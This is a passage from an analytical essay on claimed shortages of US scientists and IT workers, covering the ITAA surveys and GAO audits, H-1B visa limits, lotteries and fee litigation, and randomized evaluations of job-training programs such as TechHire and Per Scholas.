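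By then physicists were already having trouble finding jobs. The American Institute of Physics found that new PhDs did worse in the 1990 job market than their predecessors had, and in March 1992 the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Amid 'Shortage,' Young Physicists See Few Jobs." Kevin Aylesworth, a physicist who had founded the Young Scientists' Network to publicize the problem, testified at Wolpe's hearing. The introduction to the RAND collection lists mathematicians and physicists in the 1990s, and molecular and cellular biologists late in the decade, among the groups in distress, and describes these cases as surpluses.

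In biology, which accounts for half of all natural science PhDs, much of the trouble was waiting. In 2003, Teitelbaum compared the training of young bioscientists with that of about two decades earlier.

| Stage of training | Earlier | By 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD | about 6 years | 7 to 8 years |
| Temporary research posts after the PhD | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Total after the bachelor's degree | 7 to 8 years | 9 to 12 years |

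The extra years were poorly paid and often did not lead to a permanent academic job. Universities were filling posts with temporary and part-time staff, and one advertisement for an assistant professor could attract hundreds of applicants. In 1998 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that careers in life-science research were becoming less attractive to young people. Its chair, Shirley Tilghman, later said the 2002 figures made the earlier ones look "pretty good."

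The forecast probably did not cause most of this. Defense spending was falling, the economy had been in recession, and more foreign students were earning American PhDs. Bromley had worried that bright students would follow the published numbers into fields that would become overcrowded, but nobody seems to have measured how many did. A biologist who started a PhD in 1990 because of the predicted shortage would have earned it in 1997 or 1998, finished the temporary posts between 1999 and 2003, and then entered the job market that Tilghman was describing.

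## The information technology worker shortage of 1997 to 2002

In February 1997 the Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), a computer industry trade association, published a survey titled *Help Wanted*. It estimated that American companies had left about 190,000 information technology (IT) jobs unfilled in 1996 because they could not find qualified people. Early in 1998 a second survey, by ITAA and Virginia Polytechnic Institute, raised the estimate to 346,000. ITAA's president, Harris Miller, had lobbied for the 1990 law that created the H-1B visa.

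The government took up the claim within months, as described in *Information Technology* (1998), an assessment by the General Accounting Office, the congressional auditors who had looked into the National Science Foundation's forecast. Officials from the National Economic Council and three departments began discussing the IT workforce, and the Commerce and Education Departments agreed to sponsor a national convocation on it in January 1998, with ITAA as a co-sponsor. To prepare for the meeting, the Commerce Department issued *America's New Deficit: The Shortage of Information Technology Workers* on September 29, 1997.

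Commerce's main evidence was a comparison of projected job openings with new graduates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected that between 1994 and 2005 the country would need 820,000 people for new jobs in computer occupations and 227,000 more to replace people leaving them, or about 95,000 a year. In 1994 American students earned 24,553 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences. The comparison suggested a shortage of about 70,000 people a year.

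### What the auditors found

Two House Democrats, John Dingell and George Brown, asked GAO to check the department's work. The auditors accepted that demand for IT workers would probably grow. They objected mainly to the supply side of the comparison, because most people entered computing jobs without a computing degree. National Science Foundation figures for 1993 showed that only about 25 percent of people in these jobs had a degree in computer and information science. The others had studied business, mathematics, engineering, psychology and other fields.

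A quarter of 95,000 is 23,750, which is close to the number of degrees that Commerce found alarming. The match suggests that a gap of this size was normal for the occupation, though it doesn't prove that supply was adequate, since some computing graduates take other work. Commerce had also left out workers whom employers would retrain, as well as 15,187 degrees and awards below bachelor's level that appeared in its own report. It stressed that computing degrees had fallen by more than 40 percent since 1986, but 1986 was the record year, and the number had been fairly stable through the 1990s. Peter House had also counted missing degrees from a peak.

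Two months later, GAO published employment figures that weakened the comparison further. *Information Technology Workers* (1998) reported that computer occupations had grown by nearly 90,000 jobs a year from 1987 to 1997, while colleges awarded about 48,000 IT degrees a year at all levels during the 1990s. Employers had therefore been filling many more jobs than new IT graduates alone could fill, which Commerce's arithmetic implied they could not do. The 820,000 new jobs in the projection averaged about 75,000 a year, fewer than employers had just been adding, although the two figures come from different surveys. The bureau's next projection was higher, at 113,000 new jobs a year from 1996 to 2006.

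The projection also offered little support for training more programmers in particular. It showed jobs growing by 92 percent for systems analysts and 90 percent for computer scientists and engineers, but by 12 percent for programmers, slightly less than for jobs in general.

ITAA's survey had a different problem, a low response rate. Of the 2,000 large and midsize companies in its random sample, 271 replied, or about 14 percent. GAO wanted at least 75 percent before generalizing to the whole country. Firms struggling to hire had more reason than others to answer a questionnaire about hiring trouble. If the firms that did not reply had half as many vacancies as those that did, the national estimate would drop from 190,000 to about 108,000. Nobody knows the right adjustment. ITAA also had not established how long the jobs had been open, whether the pay offered was enough to attract qualified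 people, or whether companies counted posts held by contractors as vacant.

The second survey had a higher response rate, with 532 completed interviews out of 1,493, or 36 percent. Because the two surveys had different samples and response rates, the increase from 190,000 to 346,000 is not evidence that vacancies nearly doubled in a year. The larger figure is also hard to reconcile with official statistics, which show about 1.9 million people working in computer occupations in 1997. There would have been nearly one vacancy for every five workers, unless ITAA was counting many jobs that the government did not classify as computer occupations.

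Commerce had also cited pay rises. A consulting firm's survey put raises for computer network staff at 7.4 percent between 1996 and 1997, and the newspaper *Computerworld* found raises of more than 10 percent in 11 of the 26 jobs it tracked. GAO replied that from 1983 to 1997, weekly earnings in computer occupations had grown about as fast as those of all professionals, or slightly more slowly for systems analysts and scientists.

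This reply is weaker than it appears because its comparison starts in 1983, while employers were complaining about 1996 and 1997. Arrow and Capron had criticized Blank and Stigler on the same grounds, for judging a recent complaint about engineers against a trend that began in 1929. GAO partly conceded the point by acknowledging that the latest raises might show the market tightening.

GAO wrote that the weakness of one report should not lead anyone to conclude that there was no shortage, only that the country needed better data. Commerce replied that its report had explored the possibility of a shortage but had never concluded that one existed. GAO pointed to the report's title and left its own text unchanged. House had offered much the same defense as Commerce in 1992, when he described a study of "future scarcities" as hypothetical.

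ITAA was less conciliatory. Its officials said that the audit "misses the bigger picture," as Nextgov's *IT lobbying group defends stance on worker shortage* reported. They pointed to newspaper pages full of job adverts, thousands of openings on websites, employers' efforts to keep staff, and starting salaries for computer science graduates that averaged over $40,000. The adverts are no better as evidence of a shortage than they were for engineers in the 1950s. College placement offices, however, reported that offers to computer science majors averaged about $37,200 in 1997 and that only computer engineers averaged above $40,000, though another year of raises might have closed some of the gap. Representative Brown defended the audit, saying that "a bad number can be more dangerous than no number at all."

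### How tight the market was

The best evidence for the industry's side came from GAO's second report. Unemployment in computer occupations was 1.3 percent in 1997, the lowest in the eleven years the report covered.

| | 1989 | 1991 | 1994 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, computer occupations (percent) | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment, all professional specialties (percent) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
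| Unemployment, all workers (percent) | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Average starting offer to IT majors (1997 dollars) | 37,000 | n/a | 35,000 | 37,500 |

In 1991, computer workers were more likely than other professionals to be unemployed, but by 1997 they were much less likely to be.

Starting pay also rose between 1994 and 1997. The average offer to graduates of any major for a computer job went from $34,100 to $37,200, an increase of 9 percent after inflation. The figures exclude bonuses, so they may understate what employers were paying. But the 1997 average was only slightly above the 1989 one, so much of the increase made up for what new graduates had lost in the early 1990s.

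The labor market was clearly tight by 1997, and some specialties may well have had a dynamic shortage. But the figures were about as consistent with 50,000 hard-to-fill jobs as with 346,000, and Congress had to decide how many foreign workers to admit without knowing which number was closer.

### Raising the visa limit

The H-1B visa allows an American employer to bring in a foreign professional for three years, usually renewable for three more. The employer must pay at least the prevailing local wage or what it pays similar staff, whichever is higher. Most employers do not have to show that they looked for an American first, so a visa petition is not in itself evidence of a shortage. Congress limited new visas to 65,000 a year, and employers first reached that limit in fiscal year 1997.

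| Fiscal years | Annual limit | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 65,000 | Immigration Act of 1990 |
| 1999 and 2000 | 115,000 | American Competitiveness and Workforce Improvement Act of 1998 |
| 2001 to 2003 | 195,000 | American Competitiveness in the Twenty-first Century Act of 2000 |
| 2004 | 65,000 | Return to the 1990 limit |

The 1998 law would have lowered the limit to 107,500 in 2001 and to 65,000 after that, but Congress replaced those limits before either cut took effect. The 1998 law also charged employers a fee to pay for training Americans. The 2000 law exempted universities and nonprofit research bodies from the limit.

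Visa use can rise and fall with demand, because a programmer from Bangalore can start within months and employers can stop applying if demand falls. Use roughly followed this pattern. Employers used about 164,000 of the 195,000 visas in fiscal year 2001, and then about 80,000 in each of the next two years. However, people who had already arrived could stay, and Congress had approved the highest limit in October 2000, seven months after technology shares peaked.

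Visas also make the wage test harder to interpret, because they relieve the pressure that would otherwise raise pay. *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001), a National Research Council committee report ordered by Congress, judged that there were enough H-1B workers to keep IT wages from rising as fast as one would expect in a tight market. *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the US* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2017) used a model of the computer industry to estimate what would have happened by 2001 if firms had been unable to increase their hiring of foreign computer scientists after 1994. It estimated that American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more and that 6.1 to 10.8 percent more Americans would have worked in the field, but that IT products would have been more expensive. These simulations depend on assumptions about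 how easily firms can replace one worker with another, but they suggest that the visas held pay down a little and so made the market look slacker than it was.

### The bust and the forecast of 2002

The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Firms that design and run computer systems for others cut their staff from about 1.3 million in 2001 to 1.1 million in 2003. Unemployment among programmers rose from 1.6 percent in 1997 to about 6 percent in 2002, close to the rate for all American workers and about three times the full-employment rate that Hira cites for computer work.

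ITAA published shortage figures throughout the period. Critics best remember the forecast in its May 2002 report, *Bouncing Back: Jobs, Skills and the Continuing Demand for IT Workers*. Hiring managers expected to need about 1.15 million IT workers over the next twelve months, and ITAA calculated that about 578,000 of those jobs would stay empty for lack of qualified people. ITAA also estimated in the report that the IT workforce, which it defined far more broadly than the government did, had shrunk from 10.4 million to 9.9 million during 2001.

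The forecasts of the two previous years help to explain how both numbers could appear in one document.

| ITAA report | Workers employers expected to need in a year | Jobs ITAA expected to stay empty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.6 million | 843,000 | 53 percent |
| 2001 | 900,000 | 425,000 | 47 percent |
| 2002 | 1.15 million | 578,000 | 50 percent |

ITAA based these figures on what hiring managers told it about their own plans and difficulties. The forecast share of jobs that would go unfilled was always about half, both at the height of the boom and in the middle of the bust, so the forecast rose and fell with hiring plans and hardly reflected how many people were looking for work. A manager in 2002 might have been thinking of how hard it can be to find one person with five particular skills, even when hundreds of people apply.

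Students had responded to the boom. Someone who enrolled in September 1997, the month of Commerce's report, would have graduated in the spring of 2001, just after a recession began. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, bachelor's degrees in computing rose from about 24,500 in 1996 to a peak of about 59,500 in 2004, when the class that enrolled at the end of the boom was finishing. They then fell to about 38,000 by 2009. Interest among new students had dropped much earlier. Jay Vegso of the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, reported in 2005 that the share of freshmen planning to major in computer science fell by more than 60 percent between 2000 and 2004.

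This pattern looks much more like a cobweb cycle than anything Folk found among engineers, although students were reacting to news of layoffs as well as to pay. The number of degrees awarded was still falling several years after the bust ended, which gave later campaigners for more programmers an easy starting point.

In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2019), Hombert and Matray followed skilled workers in France who began their careers in the information and communication industries in the late 1990s. These workers started on about 5 percent more than similar workers in other industries, but fifteen years later they earned about 6 percent less. Hombert and Matray attribute the reversal to skills that went out of date quickly. The study did not test a training program, and American workers who joined the boom may have fared better. Still, it is a reason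 not to judge a field by its starting salaries in a good year.

### Visa lotteries as a test

The boom years can't show whether employers could have filled their jobs without H-1B visas, because the firms that hired many H-1B workers were also growing for other reasons. After the limit returned to 65,000, employers began to file more petitions than there were visas, and the government chose among them by lottery. This created something close to a randomized trial of the visa.

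Suppose two firms with 100 employees each want to hire one foreign engineer, but only one firm gets a visa. If the firm without the visa hires somebody else, both end up with 101 employees, and the visa has changed only who holds the job. If it can't find anyone, it stays at 100, as expected in a shortage. If the firm with the visa grows to 103 because the engineer's work creates jobs for colleagues, the visa has added two other jobs as well.

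Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, matched applicants in the H-1B visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 to tax records and patents. In those years officials accepted petitions in order of arrival and drew lots only among those that arrived on the day the total reached the limit. Winning an extra visa did not significantly raise a firm's total employment, so H-1B workers largely took jobs that the firm would otherwise have given to others. Winning firms did not obtain noticeably more patents, and there was some evidence that their average pay fell and their profits rose. These results resemble the case in which both firms end up with 101 people, and they count against the claim that firms could find nobody else.

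Mahajan, Morales, Shih and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*. They studied the lottery of April 2007, when petitions exceeded the limit within two days and nearly all applicants for regular visas were entered. They used Census Bureau records on individual employees as well as firms, so they could distinguish immigrants from people born in the United States. Winning firms hired more college-educated immigrants, grew, and were more likely to survive. The gains were largest among small, productive firms with many skilled staff. On balance, native-born graduates did not lose jobs at the winning firms, although the effect varied among groups of existing employees.

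Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which firms entered each lottery. A firm whose petition arrived on the last possible day may have needed the worker less urgently than one that applied on the first morning. The 2007 lottery was also much larger, and in a small lottery ordinary changes in staffing can hide the effect of one more employee. The later study therefore deserves more weight on whether Americans lost jobs, particularly since the workers whom Doran and colleagues found displaced may have included other foreigners. The earlier study is still useful because it probably describes many firms that found it convenient to hire an H-1B worker but could have hired someone else.

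Even the more favorable study does not prove a shortage. A firm that lost the lottery and stayed smaller might have found someone at a higher salary, and a firm that won may grow partly by taking customers from the losers. Peri, Shih and Sparber (2015) tried to avoid the second problem in *Foreign and Native Skilled Workers* by comparing whole cities after the 2007 and 2008 lotteries. Where employers lost more petitions, the number of American-born computer workers stayed the same or fell, so Americans did not fill the jobs. However, most of the differences between cities came from how heavily each already relied on the visa, and only a little from chance in the lotteries.

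Some of the work may have moved abroad. Britta Glennon, in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), found that multinational companies short of H-1B visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. None of these lotteries took place during the boom, so they are better evidence of what employers do when they cannot get visas than of whether ITAA was right.

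### The $100,000 fee

Employers can now obtain 65,000 H-1B visas a year, plus another 20,000 for workers with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that added a $100,000 payment for new visas. Employers had been paying between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The new payment did not apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the United States, who receive a large share of new visas.

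If a worker stays the full six years, the fee adds about $17,000 a year to the cost of employing them. An employer with a serious vacancy might pay that for a senior engineer, but one looking for cheaper junior staff probably would not. In that respect, a high fee is a better test of need than a lottery. But firms can avoid the fee by hiring abroad. Reuters reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large users of the visa that have moved to expand in India.

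The courts have so far stopped the government from collecting the fee. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). He treated the fee as a tax that Congress had never authorized. In July, a federal appeals court in Boston refused to suspend his ruling during the government's appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

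In August 2026 the administration tried another approach. The Department of Homeland Security's draft rule, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every petition that falls under the annual limits. Its stated purpose is to recover part of the cost of running the immigration system, so this justification does not depend on whether Americans are available for the jobs. The department expects $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). That is the full number of visas under the limits, so officials assume that employers would still want all of them at that price. Universities and research organizations outside the limits would not pay.

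Trump extended the original proclamation on September 18, 2026, three days before it was due to lapse. It runs until September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026), although the Massachusetts ruling still blocks it. On September 30, a California judge also ruled against the government in a suit by employers and workers, and partly granted the injunction they sought. The government appealed on October 9 and asked for a pause in the case. IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026) reported in late October that the court would hear that request on January 14, 2027, and that appeals over the fee were pending in three federal circuits.

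## Technology training paid for by visa fees

In 1998 Congress added a training fee to the H-1B visa. Employers could fill jobs from abroad immediately, while their fees paid for scholarships and courses in the fields where they were hiring, so that they would eventually need fewer visas. By 2021 the fees had paid for more than $1 billion of technical training run by the US Department of Labor, according to *Training for High-Tech Jobs* (Tessler, Schaberg and colleagues, 2021).

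Fee income is a poor guide to shortages because it rises whenever employers use more visas, whatever their reasons. Whether the people trained replace any foreign workers depends on who they are and which jobs they train for.

The best test came from TechHire and the Strengthening Working Families Initiative, two grant programs that President Obama launched in 2015 under the 1998 law. In June 2016 the Labor Department awarded $150 million to 39 TechHire partnerships in 25 states and $54 million to 14 Strengthening Working Families partnerships in 13 states, according to its *Evaluation of Strategies Used in the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative*. The partnerships, formed by workforce agencies, colleges and business groups, planned to spend four years preparing people for jobs in information technology, health care and advanced manufacturing. Most TechHire places went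 to people aged 17 to 29 who had left school and had trouble finding work, or to people with disabilities, limited English or criminal records. Strengthening Working Families served low-income parents who needed child care before they could train.

Few of these people were likely candidates for H-1B jobs, which normally require a bachelor's degree. The department's call for applications allowed entry-level training as long as it offered a clear path to something better. The grants therefore aimed both to reduce employers' need for foreign professionals and to help people whom employers tend to turn away. A program could achieve one aim without the other. A short course that gets a young parent a first job in health care may be well worth the money, but it doesn't help a software company that needs engineers.

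### The trial of five programs

The department hired Westat, a research company, and MDRC, a nonprofit that tests social programs, to evaluate the grants. They ran a randomized trial in five of the 53 programs: TechHire in New York City, in Tampa and on Florida's east coast, and Strengthening Working Families in Denver and Vermont. Between April 2018 and January 2020, 952 eligible applicants joined the trial. A lottery gave 518 of them access to the programs and put 434 in a control group, whose members could still take other courses they found themselves.

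The programs had been running for about two years when the trial started, and they then had to find roughly twice as many applicants as planned. They fell short, so the evaluators combined the five programs into one sample. That sample can show whether the programs worked on average, but it is too small to show much about any one of them.

*Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Gasper, Baier and colleagues, 2023) covers the first two years of results. *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper, 2025) adds the third. The training and job details come from a survey about 18 months after the lottery, and the yearly earnings come from a national database of wages reported by employers.

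| | Offered the program | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed any training (percent) | 43 | 21 |
| Completed IT training (percent) | 21 | 8 |
| Obtained a credential (percent) | 34 | 15 |
| Job closely related to training (percent) | 46 | 37 |
| Employed at the time of the survey (percent) | 61 | 58 |
| Average earnings, second year | $18,699 | $17,997 |
| Worked at some point in the third year (percent) | 76 | 80 |
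| Average earnings, third year | about $22,000 | about $22,000 |

The programs doubled the share of people who finished a course and more than doubled the share with a credential, but they had little effect on earnings. The program group earned $702 more in the second year, a difference small enough to be chance, and no more in the third, by which time the evaluators had expected people to be trained and in work. The program group was more likely to work in a job related to its training, but those jobs were no more likely to come with benefits or good chances of promotion.

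Without a control group, the same grants would have looked successful. Gasper, Baier and Appel-Newby (2025), in *Employment and Earnings Outcomes of TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Program Participants*, followed 13,029 participants in the grant programs. Of these, 59 percent earned more in the second year after they enrolled than in the year before, and the average increase was $8,087 after inflation. But people often sign up for training when they have just lost a job or are earning unusually little, and many would have recovered anyway. In the trial, the control group's average earnings rose by about $4,000 between the second and third years without help from the grants.

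### Why the training did not raise pay

The evaluators thought that too few people had finished. Even in the program group, more than half did not complete a course and about two-thirds had no credential. Staff blamed the need to earn money, family obligations, transport, and poor screening, which let in applicants who had little interest in the field or were badly suited to it. Across all 53 programs, education was the best predictor of who would finish. Completion rates were lowest among people aged 16 to 24 from low-income homes who had at most a high school diploma, a group much like the one TechHire set out to reach.

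Gasper and colleagues also pointed out that most of the five programs trained people for entry-level work, and someone who already has an entry-level job gains little from training for another. In Denver and in Vermont, where unemployment was below 3 percent, programs lost potential trainees because local employers were offering well above the minimum wage to people with no training.

Employers were less involved in the grant programs than planned. Staff in all five programs said employers preferred experienced people to those who had just finished a course, and more than 70 percent of trainees who had struggled to find work in their field blamed a lack of experience. Paid internships might have helped, but only the New York program arranged many.

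That program, at LaGuardia Community College, looked like the exception. It screened applicants more strictly for interest in the field, taught more advanced IT skills, and placed 35 of its 77 program-group members in paid internships. In the second year, 86 percent of the program group worked, 25 percentage points more than in the control group. They also earned $3,614 more, though with so few people that difference could be chance. The evaluators took these results as a sign that better-designed programs can succeed. They may be right, but one of five small programs will often stand out by luck, and by the third year the Labor Department found no significant differences between the programs. LaGuardia's students had also started with the most education.

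The long-term unemployed made a similar brief gain. In the second year, 67 percent of those in the program group worked, compared with 51 percent in the control group. By the third year, there was no significant difference between the long-term unemployed and other trainees.

The pandemic may have contributed to the lack of a significant gain, since it began just as many trainees were looking for work. Employment and earnings fell in both groups during its first year and rose in both during the next, and the groups did not differ significantly in any of those quarters. Training therefore did not protect people from the slump. The trial cannot show what training would have done in a normal economy, because everyone in it was looking for work or working under the same unusual conditions. But if the pandemic had only delayed a gain, some of it should have appeared in the third year, when earnings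 were recovering.

### Ready to Work

An earlier set of grants helps test whether TechHire failed because its trainees had too little schooling. In 2014 the Labor Department awarded 24 partnerships a total of $170 million for Ready to Work, a program to prepare the long-term unemployed for occupations that foreign workers were filling, according to the department's *Ready to Work Partnership Grant Evaluation* (2022). *Providing Employment Services to the Long-Term Unemployed* (Klerman, Herr and colleagues, 2022) summarizes randomized trials of four of the programs, in Maryland, San Francisco, Rochester in New York State, and Portland, Oregon. The roughly 3,600 participants were 45 years old on average, and about half or more had a bachelor's degree, so on paper they were much closer than TechHire's trainees to qualifying for the jobs that H-1B workers do.

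In three of the four programs, the program group earned more credentials than the control group. Most were certificates for finishing a short course, and few were professional certifications. The programs did not raise earnings, individually or combined, between one year and two and a half years after the lottery, the period the evaluators had chosen in advance as their main test. Over about four years, the only sign of an earnings gain was in Portland three years after the lottery, and it did not last.

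The San Francisco program taught business administration, digital marketing and the use of Salesforce, a brand of sales software. Its measured effect on earnings depended heavily on the data source. Abt Associates' *Ready to Work Interim Impact Report* found that 31 percent of the program group had earned a credential after 18 months, compared with 6 percent of the control group. In interviews about their current jobs, the program group reported pay equivalent to $37,271 a year, 31 percent more than the control group's $28,438, counting people without work as earning nothing. But in employers' wage reports for roughly the same period, the program group earned $9,345 a quarter, less than 3 percent more than the control group's $9,104.

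Wage reports leave out freelance work, which some people in San Francisco did. But 11 percent of the program group and 9 percent of the control group described themselves as independent contractors, too small a difference to explain much. The survey reached only about four-fifths of the sample and relied on self-reports, while the wage reports covered nearly everyone. The wage reports are therefore more reliable, especially as they also showed no lasting gain in later years. Training providers usually advertise their success with surveys of graduates, which are even weaker evidence because they have no control group.

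The interim report also gives a range for the true effect, from a loss of $854 a quarter to a gain of $1,334. The top of the range is about 15 percent of the control group's earnings, so the trial had not ruled out a gain that many people would think worth paying for. Abt Global, as the firm is now called, acknowledges that the samples may have been too small to detect effects that would matter for policy. The estimate for all four programs combined is more precise, which makes the absence of a gain there more persuasive.

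Two other explanations are the recovery after the 2007 to 2009 recession and the help available elsewhere. Unemployment fell throughout the grant period, and many experienced workers found jobs without the program. Staff reported that the people who did enroll faced more obstacles than the staff had planned for. The control groups also used ordinary public job centers. In Maryland the program group spent an average of 15 weeks in training and related activities, only 7 weeks more than the control group. The U.S. Department of Labor concluded that future programs need to provide considerably more than people would get anyway.

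### Programs that did raise earnings

At about the same time, some sector programs were producing large gains. A sector program screens applicants, trains them for jobs in one industry with advice from employers there, and helps place them in jobs afterwards. MDRC's WorkAdvance trial tested one such design at four nonprofit organizations, with applicants from 2011 to 2013. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the results for about 2,560 people. The table shows how the program group differed from the control group.

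| Organization | Industry | Share working in the target industry after two years (points) | Average yearly earnings, years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | +42 | +$4,877 (31 percent) |
| Towards Employment, northeast Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | +18 | +$1,532 (12 percent) |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport, manufacturing | +23 | +$870 (6 percent) |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Environmental clean-up, pest control | +11 | −$90 (−1 percent) |

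Taken together, the four providers raised earnings by 13 percent. Only Per Scholas's gain was clearly too large to be chance on its own. Per Scholas was also the only one of the four with long experience of running a sector program. In *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy*, Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) found that results were better where the provider had more experience and employers' demands shaped the services more closely.

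Per Scholas taught a 15-week course in the Bronx that prepared students for industry certificates in computer support and networking. It looked for applicants who could finish the course but were not qualified enough to find a good job easily without it. Most were Black or Hispanic, 87 percent were unemployed, and 63 percent had some education beyond high school. Almost four in five finished within 18 months, nearly twice the completion rate in the TechHire programs.

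The follow-up now covers ten years. The figures below are from Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), a summary from Arnold Ventures, which also paid for the long-term follow-up studies.

| Year after the lottery | Per Scholas group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 (14 percent) |
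| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 (15 percent) |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 (6 percent) |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 (5 percent) |

The gains in years 9 and 10 are no longer distinguishable from chance. The control group may have been catching up, or the gains may have continued but become harder to detect because people's earnings vary more as their careers go on. Over the ten years, the Per Scholas group earned about $42,000 more in total than the control group, although the researchers had to estimate earnings for two missing quarters. The program cost $5,754 per person in 2013, about the same as the $5,154 to $7,971 per person that Ready to Work spent, so spending per person does not explain why one program succeeded and the other failed.

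An earlier trial of Per Scholas, with 443 applicants, found a gain of 32 percent in the second year. At the time, the course focused on computer repair, so the organization has succeeded with two different curricula. But both trials took place in the Bronx, and researchers are still testing whether the program works in other cities.

Year Up, a year-long program for people aged 18 to 24, produced even larger gains in more places. Students spend six months learning technical and workplace skills and six months as interns, often at large companies, mostly in IT and finance. In a trial of 2,544 people at eight sites, the program group earned about 40 percent more than the control group in the second and third years, and a 2026 update by Social Programs That Work puts the gain in the seventh year at 30 percent, or $8,251. The program's net cost was $23,135 a person, and a study that Katz and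 colleagues cite put the benefits over the first five years at $38,484, mostly in higher earnings for the students.

### What the successful programs had in common

Extra employment explains only part of these gains. WorkAdvance raised the number of quarters in which people worked by about 5 percent and their earnings by 13 percent. For extra employment alone to explain the rise in earnings, the added quarters would have had to pay about two and a half times the usual amount, so people must also have been getting better jobs. Per Scholas moved its students into occupations where average pay was about $12,600 a year higher than in the control group's occupations. Network administration, one of the most common jobs among its graduates, paid over $60,000 on average. Among Towards Employment's trainees, the most common job in the target industries was personal care aide, which paid about $13,000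 on average.

St. Nick's Alliance shows why the choice of job matters. It got more people into environmental work and pest control, but those industries paid about the same as the jobs participants would otherwise have had, so their earnings did not change. TechHire trainees also found related jobs without earning more.

Screening raises the chance that people will finish a course. The lottery takes place after screening, so both groups have passed it and the results aren't inflated by picking people who would have done well anyway. But a 31 percent gain among people who passed Per Scholas's tests and interviews is weak evidence of what would happen if a government offered the same course to everyone who walked into a job center.

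Katz and colleagues considered why employers do not provide such profitable training themselves. Suppose a $6,000 course would make a technician worth $5,000 a year more to any firm with a computer network. An employer that paid for the course would lose much of the return, because it would have to raise the technician's salary or lose the technician to a rival that offered more. The technician would gain from paying for the course but may lack savings and may not know which certificates employers respect. So nobody pays for it, although the extra output would cover the cost within two years. A nonprofit can fill this gap by teaching skills many firms want and awarding a certificate they recognize. If this explanation is right, the gains should last, because the barrier to training remains.

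Another possibility is that good providers notice changes in demand early and train people for occupations where pay is temporarily high. This explanation is the closest to a dynamic shortage, and it implies that the gains should fade as other people learn the same skills. Katz and colleagues favored the lasting barrier because WorkAdvance's effects had persisted for six years, and those of Project Quest, which gives adults in San Antonio one to three years of health care training, had persisted for eleven. Later results showed that Per Scholas's gains faded in years 9 and 10. This is only weak evidence for the temporary advantage, because IT certificates may go out of date faster than nursing qualifications, much as the skills of French technology workers went out of date after the boom of the late 1990s.

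A third explanation is that the gains come from coaching, interview practice and staff who vouch for applicants with employers. Towards Employment and Madison Strategies provided an unplanned test of this. At first they tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before any training, but they largely dropped the approach because the results were poor. Later participants, almost all of whom trained first, gained more, but the difference could have been due to chance, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two approaches. A trial with young people in Uganda gives better evidence about certificates. Vocational training that led to a recognized qualification produced more lasting gains than training of the same length inside one firm.

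### What a null result shows

TechHire's failure to raise pay does not by itself rule out a shortage. In a severe shortage, employers would hire people from both the training and control groups, and if all of them found well-paid jobs, the measured effect of the training would also be zero. But about 80 percent of the control group worked in the third year, and the group's average earnings of $22,000 come to roughly $27,500 per worker. Employers competing for a scarce skill pay more than that. These earnings fit a market with plenty of ordinary jobs, like the ones in Vermont that drew applicants away from the program.

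The better evidence on shortages is how employers treated newly trained applicants. Barnow and colleagues list lowering entry requirements as a standard response to a shortage, yet employers at all five sites still preferred experienced candidates. They may have been short of senior staff, which a course of a few months cannot supply, but a shortage of beginners is much less plausible. A proper test would compare pay for junior and senior staff in the same occupation, since a shortage of only senior staff should raise only senior pay.

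The second possibility is poor training, which a rough calculation helps to distinguish from too little training. Per Scholas increased the share of people with a relevant credential by about 45 percentage points and average earnings by $4,877, or about $10,800 for each additional credential. The TechHire programs increased the share by 18 points. If their credentials had been worth as much, the program group would have earned about $2,000 a year more than the control group. The actual difference was $702 in the second year and roughly nothing in the third. The calculation assumes that programs raise pay only through credentials, which exaggerates what a certificate is worth, and a trial with 952 people cannot measure earnings precisely. Still, it suggests that low completion was not the whole problem and that the TechHire credentials led to worse jobs than Per Scholas's did.

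It is harder to judge how much the trainees' backgrounds explain the poor results. Ready to Work enrolled people with far more education than TechHire did, and it did not raise their earnings either, so lack of schooling cannot be a general explanation. But those participants were also older and had been out of work for a long time, which may put employers off. A trial that gave different kinds of applicants the same course could answer the question. The closest thing to such a trial is the comparison of early and late results for TechHire's long-term unemployed, which covers too few people to be conclusive.

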